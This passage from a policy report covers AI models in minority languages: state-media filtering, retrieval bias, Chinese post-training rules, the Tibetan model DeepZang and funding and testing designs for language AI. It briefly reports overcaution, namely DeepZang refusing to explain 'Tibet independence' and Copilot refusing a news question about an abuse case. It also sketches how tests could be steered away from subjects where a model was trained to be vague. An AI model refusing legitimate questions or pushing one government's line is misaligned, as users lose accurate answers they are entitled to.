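Both steps involve political judgement. Relying on the blacklist means accepting a government body's view of which sites are propaganda. Latvia is a democracy with good reason to worry about Russian disinformation, but a developer elsewhere could follow the same procedure with a list that bans opposition sites. The second step removes text by subject, whether or not it is accurate. It would delete a Kremlin article about Bucha, but also a report by exiled Russian journalists on the massacre there. A gay teenager in Riga whose first language is Russian might get worse answers because the developers removed accurate and kind Russian text about LGBT people along with the rest.

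The model can still learn about the war from its unfiltered Ukrainian, Polish and English text. That may be enough, but the benchmarks Bergmanis and colleagues used measure grammar, reading and general knowledge, so they cannot show whether the filter made political answers more accurate.

Developers also lose much less by filtering in a large language. Tilde removed a twentieth of its Russian documents and still had about 77 billion tokens. A developer who removed every state media page in Uyghur would lose more than a sixth of the text, including much of the news. It may be better to keep the text and teach the model to treat it as one party's account, but that requires people who can read Uyghur and are free to say which claims are false.

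### Looking up state media

Retrieval can bring state media into an answer even if a developer has cleaned the training text. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine. They asked in the languages of the countries involved and varied the documents the models could look up.

When the models looked up Wikipedia, their English answers agreed with it more often in seven of eight tests. When they looked up state media instead, agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of sixteen tests, stayed about the same in six and rose in two. The answers also differed more between languages when the models used only media from the country whose language the question was in. The English-language articles that a country's state media write for foreigners had the strongest effect. When the models could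 look up articles from every country in a dispute, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least.

The case where a model finds only one country's media resembles that of a Uyghur speaker whose question brings up mainly official pages. But the experiment exaggerates the danger, because real systems can search the whole web, including pages in other languages. Its four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising partisan sources. Agreement with Wikipedia is also a debatable measure of accuracy on disputed territories.

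Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, analysed real questions that people had put to AI search tools and the websites the tools cited. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's news outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when people asked in English.

The difference comes mainly from Russia and China, which account for 58% of the 2,961 citations in the own-language data. None of the 55 citations to Hungarian outlets were to state-controlled ones, although the Hungarian government controlled much of the media. The analysis covers only national languages, so it excludes Uyghur and Kurdish.

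State-controlled outlets received almost exactly the share of citations that their web traffic would predict (1.01 times), so the AI tools favoured them less than the headline figures suggest. Commercial outlets with similar traffic received only 0.61 times their predicted share. This may be because state outlets are free to read, while commercial ones often have paywalls or block crawlers. Carragher found no preference for state-controlled media in a larger set of answers to mostly English questions. He treats all the AI results as hypotheses for others to test.

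### Rules that shape post-training

Chinese law gives developers strong reasons to train their models towards the government's view. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a national standard with measurable requirements. Developers must exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and check at least 4,000 items by hand in each collection of training text. They must also test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The wider rules prohibit content that "harms the national image", and a model needs official approval before the public can use it.

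Such rules may produce a slant that comparing languages would miss. Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China in both Chinese and English. If Chinese training text were the only cause, the slant should be weaker in English. The result suggests that DeepSeek's post-training adds to the slant, though the company's choice of English text could also be responsible.

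Companies can use this route too. In 2025 xAI acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. A company can also hide differences between a chatbot's answers in different languages by secretly translating every question into English. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove the visible differences but not the influence of whoever shaped the training text.

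### Models that the Chinese state pays for

China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians, and 1.7 million Koreans, according to government statistics that Ryan and colleagues cite. These are small markets in a country of 1.4 billion people, and the leading Chinese models handle the languages poorly. The state pays for AI work in these languages, as other governments do for Welsh or Icelandic, but it openly wants to use some of the results to monitor what people write.

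The clearest example is a national laboratory that the education ministry set up in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing. It develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its website describes a planned "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect posts, pictures and videos, identify their subjects and mood, and issue warnings. The laboratory shares language data with six regional universities. It also wants to analyse posts in countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, where many people speak these languages.

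Commercial censorship companies have a similar need. ASPI found a job advertisement for a content reviewer who could read Tibetan and Uyghur, which suggests that software cannot yet review content in those languages without human help.

Most of this evidence comes from Chinese institutions' own websites, tenders and announcements, so it is good evidence of what the state intends and funds. It is weaker evidence of what the systems can do, because laboratories everywhere promise more than they deliver. The Human Rights Foundation, a critic of authoritarian governments, paid for the report. Korean is an unusual case because South Korea provides a large market for models in the language. Not all the Chinese work is for monitoring. In 2025 the border city of Khorgos got an AI service from DeepSeek that answers questions about public services in Uyghur, Kazakh, Russian and Chinese.

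The same software that turns Tibetan speech into text can help a farmer who cannot write or help the police search phone calls. Open datasets carry this risk too, because anyone can use them, including a government that wants to monitor the people who donated their voices.

#### Two Tibetan models

In November 2025 Xizang University in Lhasa launched SunshineGLM, a Tibetan model with hundreds of billions of parameters. According to Xinhua's *Tibetan large language foundation model launched in Lhasa* (2025), the university trained it on 28.8 billion tokens of Tibetan, including news, law and medicine. *Yangguang Qingyan*, the developers' paper, says they started with GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and trained it further on Tibetan text and example answers.

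FineWeb2 contains only about 161,000 Tibetan pages. They would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens each to match the amount of text the university used, so most of the university's text must have come from elsewhere. A state university can presumably get archives from official publishers and newspapers that no foreign developer could get. Xinhua reported that the public would be able to use the model once it was registered with regulators.

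A company in Lhasa released another Tibetan model, DeepZang, to the public in March 2026. DeepZang was the first to complete the national registration, according to *DeepZang is released!* (2026). Tibetan Review's *China launches 'World's first Tibetan large language model'* (2026) reports that the company's chairman said the model would prevent the spread of "distorted ideologies and values".

*Deepzang the digital propaganda front in China's Tibet narrative*, by the advocacy group International Campaign for Tibet, includes translations of questions that users asked in Tibetan and DeepZang's answers. Asked whether Tibet was historically part of China, DeepZang answered that it had been since ancient times. An answer about the Dalai Lama began with an ordinary history of the title, then called the current Dalai Lama a hypocrite and a tool of foreign forces. DeepZang refused to explain what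 "Tibet independence" means, and told users who asked about the Tibetan national anthem or self-immolation protests to ask for "legally compliant content".

The group campaigns against Chinese policy and selected which exchanges to publish, so the exchanges do not show how DeepZang answers questions on other subjects, such as crops or fevers. They are still strong evidence that DeepZang repeats the government's positions on the subjects the government cares about most. DeepZang's maker is a company that needed official approval, which shows that a government can control a model's answers without owning the model. Some Tibetan users welcomed DeepZang as a breakthrough for their language. Others complained about the price and bad translations, and a few suspected that it was mainly for show.

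Tibetans in India had already built a Tibetan AI before DeepZang was publicised as the first, as Nyidon points out in *China's 'first Tibetan AI' claim contested as Dharamshala's Monlam AI predates DeepZang*. A centre led by the monk Geshe Lobsang Monlam launched Monlam AI in 2023, with tools for translation, speech and old Buddhist texts. China has banned access to it, according to the International Campaign for Tibet, so Tibetans in Lhasa cannot easily compare its answers with DeepZang's.

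## Funding and oversight designs for AI

Most governments and donors have not yet decided who should pay for AI in neglected languages or who should check its answers. They can choose from at least five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on AI providers | AI companies, and probably their customers | the monthly charge that funds APTN in Canada | companies can move revenue to products outside the levy |
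| Grant through a buffer body | taxpayers or donors | Te Māngai Pāho in New Zealand | the funder can cut it in any budget |
| Legal duty to serve and test listed languages | AI companies | EU reports on moderators per language | a company can report a poor service without improving it |
| Advance commitment to buy data | governments or donors | a fund for children's vaccines | nobody has a reliable way to price the data |
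| Community ownership | whoever the community can persuade | Te Hiku Media in New Zealand | control does not bring in money |

A country can combine these designs. For example, a levy could supply the money, and a buffer body could spend it on data that speakers of the language own.

### A levy and a worked budget

A levy would take a fixed share of what AI companies earn in a country and give it to a fund for that country's smaller languages. No country seems to have tried one, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the companies earn $300 million a year and pay 1% of it, or $3 million. The law would give 60% of that to data and post-training, 25% to independent testing and 15% to a reserve.

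| Use of the money | Normal year | Revenue halves, same percentages | Revenue halves, testing protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and post-training | $1.8 million | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Independent testing | $750,000 | $375,000 | $750,000 |
| Reserve | $450,000 added | $225,000 added | $150,000 withdrawn |

In a normal year the fund spends $2.55 million. In the earlier invented example, making a model work well in one language cost $2 million a year, so the levy could pay for only one such language.

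If revenue halves and the percentages stay the same, testing and everything else lose half their money. That is a poor way to share the loss, because published examples remain usable when funding stops, but last year's test results are little help in judging this year's model. Under the rule in the last column, the fund stops saving and uses the reserve to keep testing at its full level. One normal year's savings would then protect testing for three bad years. If the fund tried to protect all its spending, the same savings would cover less than half of the first year's shortfall.

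Revenue from AI can fall even while people use it more. Competition may push prices down, or customers may switch to open-weight models they run themselves. A company could also include its chatbot in an office package and record the income as something else. APTN has a similar problem when viewers leave cable. A lower rate on all digital revenue would be harder to avoid but would draw more opposition. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and a smaller country would have even less power to resist.

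A levy also raises money only where AI companies earn it. That could work for Welsh, because British customers spend a lot on AI. It would do little for Hausa in Niger. If companies earned $5 million a year there, a 1% levy would raise $50,000.

### A grant through a buffer body

AI work in Hausa therefore needs money from other governments or donors. A buffer body between funders and applicants could choose which applicants to fund, as Te Māngai Pāho does. The coalition that the Gates Foundation convened in September 2026 has not yet settled its governance, so it could create such a body. Repeated testing would require donors to commit money for longer than a typical grant lasts.

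The body would also need to stay out of editorial decisions. In broadcasting, a funder can choose a programme and leave the script to its editor, but a fund that pays for example answers can easily end up approving each one. Approving an answer about the army's conduct in northern Nigeria is an editorial decision, even if that answer is one of thousands in a spreadsheet.

### When one minister appoints both boards

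Even if the levy brings in its full $3 million, a minister who appoints both the fund's board and the testers' board could influence what the model says and what it is tested on. The fund's board could hire a contractor who writes vague example answers about elections, prisons and the minister's own department. The testers' board could decide to concentrate on health and farming, a choice that is easy to defend. The model would then pass without being tested on the subjects where it learned to be vague, and nobody would have given an order or broken a rule. Radio Bantu and TRT Kurdî also had steady income, and their governments controlled them through appointments.

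Testers should publish results by subject, because including a few political questions would not help much if they published only a single score. On a test of 1,000 questions, 30 of them about the government, a model that got all 30 wrong and 90% of the rest right would still score 87.3%.

The simplest protection is for different people to appoint the two boards. Universities and speakers' organisations could choose the testers, for example. The law could also require the testers' 25% to be paid to them directly, so that the fund cannot withhold it after an embarrassing result. A government with a secure majority could still change the law, as one did with S4C's funding formula, but it would have to do so in public.

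### A duty to serve and test

A law could make AI providers serve certain languages, test their models in them and publish the results, instead of charging them money. The EU already has a mild version of this for social media. Article 42 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to report "the human resources" they devote to moderating content in each official language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and training, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

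These reports have exposed some large gaps. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024 but nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok also claimed to cover at least one official language of every member state, which can still be true because English is an official language of Malta and Ireland. A company could make a similar claim about an AI model that works badly in Irish.

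The reports also allow comparisons between languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined six platforms' figures with estimates of how much people post in each language. Smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Even Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

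However, publication alone did not persuade TikTok to hire an Irish moderator, and the reports took years to become comparable. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, compared four platforms' reports from late 2024 and early 2025 and found that they varied considerably in completeness. The first reports in a common format were due only in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Even after that, Checkstep's *User Languages and the Digital Services Act* reported that only four of eight companies met the language requirements. Checkstep sells moderation software, so it has an interest in telling companies that they fall short.

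A legal duty on AI providers should be based on the quality of their service, not just staff numbers. For each language covered, a provider could publish its rate of unsafe responses, its accuracy on questions written by outsiders and how it handles complaints. Peppin and colleagues recommend that developers report which languages they support and how well their models perform in each. But if the duty covers only the languages a company says it supports, the company can avoid it by claiming fewer. The government therefore has to draw up the list, and it may leave out languages it would rather not encourage. The EU's 24 official languages do not include Breton or any Sámi language.

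A duty to serve local languages may drive companies out of small markets. No large AI company would leave the EU to avoid testing its model in Irish, but one might well leave a country where it earns $1 million a year if serving the local languages costs $2 million. A duty also wastes money if every company collects the same examples separately. The law could let companies share the cost of collecting examples through a common fund, while each still pays to test its own model.

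Governments also have ways to press companies without a general duty. Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, suggests three:

- making investment in more languages a condition of public contracts
- adding language-specific checks to the tests that new models undergo before release
- opening the archives of public broadcasters and cultural institutions only to developers who commit to improving their models' quality and safety in the language

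The first of these is the most practical for Welsh, because the health service in Wales could refuse to buy a chatbot that gives unsafe answers in Welsh.

### Buying data that proves useful

The Center for Global Development proposes paying for language data much as donors have paid for vaccines. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers could expand production because they knew that someone would buy the doses. For languages, a central fund would reward people who supply useful local data. It would then share the data widely, which would remove the free-rider problem.

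Only speakers of a language can judge data in it, so the Center wants several of them to review each contribution. Suppose one reviewer in five will approve anything. A single reviewer then lets through 20% of the bad material, while requiring three to agree cuts that to 0.8%. But this holds only if the reviewers act independently, and in a small language the qualified reviewers may all know one another. The Center suggests choosing reviewers from culturally similar communities that are far apart, which is feasible for Hausa but not for a language spoken in only a few villages.

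Setting a price is harder for language data than for vaccines, because doses of a vaccine are much alike, while ten thousand sentences may be very useful or nearly worthless. The Center considers paying contributors according to how many more people can use services because of their data, though it admits that tracing this effect through a model's training is technically difficult. Such payments would also favour widely spoken languages unless each language had its own budget.

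A cruder method would be to train a small open-weight model with and without the new data, and pay contributors according to the improvement on a secret test. This would measure the value of the data for only one model, but contributors would know the rules in advance.

Payment on delivery also favours organisations with savings. A volunteer group in Benin cannot pay speakers for a year while it waits for its money, so the fund would have to advance some of it. Since the fund buys only data, it would not pay for testing or monitoring. In the worked budget, a purchase commitment could be used to spend the 60%, but not the 25%.

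### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, has kept recordings of its broadcasts since 1990. In 2013, elders from five local iwi encouraged the station to secure a digital future for the Māori language, according to *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019) by Dragonfly, which became the station's technical partner. The station used its archive and new recordings to build software that transcribes spoken Māori.

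*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station did this. The training data grew from about 400 hours of audio to about 5,000, and the share of words the model got wrong fell from 27% to 10%. Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers review each new version together, and the specialists can delay a release.

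They once did so with a version that had a lower error rate than the one before it. The engineers had corrected a fault that made the model lose text when a second person started speaking. But the specialists noticed that the new version no longer handled the local accent correctly. Māori speakers in the north often pronounce "wh" as "h", and earlier versions had still spelled their words correctly. The new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, which means "forward", into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

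The team suspected that 930 hours of added English audio had made the model link the "h" sound too strongly to the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages, and this solved the problem. The new version also confused the words *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists would have released it with that fault because the sentences were still grammatical. A company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have released the version that failed local speakers.

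Te Hiku also decides who may use its work. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and the station's *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations.

But ownership did not cover the costs. In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku and Dragonfly NZ$13 million over seven years, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019). That is almost NZ$1.9 million a year (about US$1.1 million). Earlier, a claim under the Treaty of Waitangi over the radio frequencies for 4G phones had funded the station's research on speech recognition, according to Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022).

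The state therefore paid for the work while the community made the decisions, much as in the better public broadcasters. The grant's seven-year length helped because it covered at least two New Zealand elections. Te Hiku also had decades of recordings and the trust of local speakers before the grant, and a new fund could not quickly create either. Papa Reo, the platform the grant paid for, may help other communities catch up. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it should let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools and keep control of their data.

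The seven years, counted from 2019, ended in 2026. Another Māori project shows how precarious such work can be without a grant of that size. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato wants three iwi to be the guardians of a synthetic Māori voice, and has not released it to the public. A Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power to run the voice, but only for a year, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

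### How broadcasters tested AI answers

Public broadcasters have already run the kind of test that the 25% could pay for. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries checked answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each organisation asked the same 30 questions, chosen from what audiences ask, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added questions about local news. They used the free versions of the assistants, as most people do.

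The journalists judged 2,709 answers to the shared questions for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), and 20% of answers had serious errors of accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

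A safety test would have missed most of this. It might even have scored Copilot well for refusing to answer a question about the Frosta case, a major Norwegian news story about a doctor accused of abusing patients. The subject of abuse probably triggered a safety filter.

The study covered 14 languages, but not Welsh, Hausa, Romansh or Sámi. This is a missed opportunity, because the BBC has journalists who work in Welsh and Hausa, and the participating Swiss and Norwegian broadcasters have sister services or departments for Romansh and Sámi.

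It also cannot show which languages get the worst answers. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% between participants, but each judged only about 120 answers, and some may have marked more strictly than others. To reliably detect a 10-percentage-point difference between two languages, testers would need about 390 answers in each, and more if they repeated the same few questions. They would also need bilingual journalists to mark some answers in both languages.

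Participants found that checking a single answer could take several hours. At three hours per answer and $50 an hour, checking 390 answers would cost $58,500. Four rounds a year would cost $234,000, less than a third of the $750,000 for testing in the worked budget. The rest could pay for safety tests and for people to write local questions. The EBU and BBC have also published a guide to the types of error they found, which a small team could use as a starting point.

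The study's results date quickly because the answers came from models that companies were offering in May and June 2025. The EBU called continuous independent monitoring essential in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). But it was still citing the same study in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), which suggests that it had not found the money or staff for regular tests.

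Broadcasters are not neutral judges either, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. A fund should therefore pay more than one group of testers and require them to publish their questions, the assistants' answers and how they marked those answers. Universities and research groups can do similar work. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) examined how AI models use Canadian journalism, and *AI Information Map* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) covers the sources that ten AI systems bring up in Hungary.

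### Where the comparison with broadcasting fails

Unlike viewers of the same broadcast, chatbot users may get different answers to the same question without knowing it. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, it answered that the war was mainly against Canada and Mexico. When a Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch, it named the European Union as the main target. Neither answer is absurd, but users who got one would not see the other.

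Testers can only sample such answers, and test conditions may differ from ordinary use. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted the blocks for the study, so the public may have been getting worse answers than the testers. Volunteers could help by donating their own conversations, if someone removes personal details first.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in AI than in broadcasting. A broadcaster can correct a mistake in its next bulletin, when many of the same people are listening. An AI company can fix its model, but it rarely tells the people who already received the wrong answer.

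A Welsh AI fund has less control over what a model says than the editor of a Welsh news programme has over tonight's bulletin. The fund can pay for excellent examples, but a company in California decides whether to use them, when to replace the model and which subjects the model avoids. A buffer body limits a minister's influence over the fund, but it gives the fund no power over the company. Starting from an open-weight model gives the fund more control, because the developer cannot take back a copy that the fund has downloaded.

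If a dataset is open to anyone, a government could use its recordings for surveillance. It could also take an honest set of examples, remove the ones it dislikes and train a model that repeats its views. A licence can forbid this, but nobody can enforce it against a state that controls its own courts. So even when the people who make a dataset are independent, the models others build with it may not be. For some languages, the safest choice may be to publish text about farming and medicine but keep voice recordings private.

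### Would better models make the fund unnecessary?

Recent tests of news answers give some support to sceptics who expect better models to close the gaps without a subsidy. When the BBC repeated its test in 2025, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. Later models did well in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, which came from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

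This is a good reason not to promise money for data decades in advance, but a much weaker reason to cut testing. Te Hiku's new version was better on average but worse for speakers in the north, and it took people who knew the accent to notice. According to the broadcasters' study, people may trust AI more as error rates fall, while a single false answer about health or a conflict can still do great harm. Even a better model will lack information about what traders in Kano started selling last month unless someone has written it down.

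Because AI may improve quickly, the law could require a review of the levy every three years. If ordinary commercial models had become as accurate in the language as in English, the fund could buy less data. In the worked budget, cutting data and post-training from $1.8 million to $600,000 would let the government lower the levy from 1% to 0.6% without cutting testing or the reserve.

### Is open data a free gift to AI companies?

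Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, told a summit in November 2026 that Māori should not keep handing their data to big technology companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Craig wants the data, and the value that comes from it, to stay with Māori. It seems unfair for volunteers to record their grandparents so that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can improve its product without paying them.

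The Center for Global Development argues that charging for access to data can hurt a language's speakers, because some developers will leave the data out and their models will serve those speakers worse. Small communities also have little bargaining power. A company that earns $120,000 a year from a language, as in the earlier example, would probably ignore the language rather than pay $500,000 for a dataset.

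But a fund can set conditions that cost a company little, such as requiring any developer that receives the data to publish its test results for the language. The Center also suggests that developers could return information about what users ask, with privacy safeguards, to help the fund decide what to collect next. Several communities could negotiate together, as Schlaepfer recommends. A levy goes further because companies that earn money in the country would already have paid for the data, although developers with no revenue there would still get it free.

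Some material should stay out of the bargain. A health ministry loses nothing if every AI company copies its vaccination leaflets, and parents benefit if the models repeat them correctly. But families may reasonably decide that no improvement in a chatbot is worth giving up recordings of their elders telling family histories.
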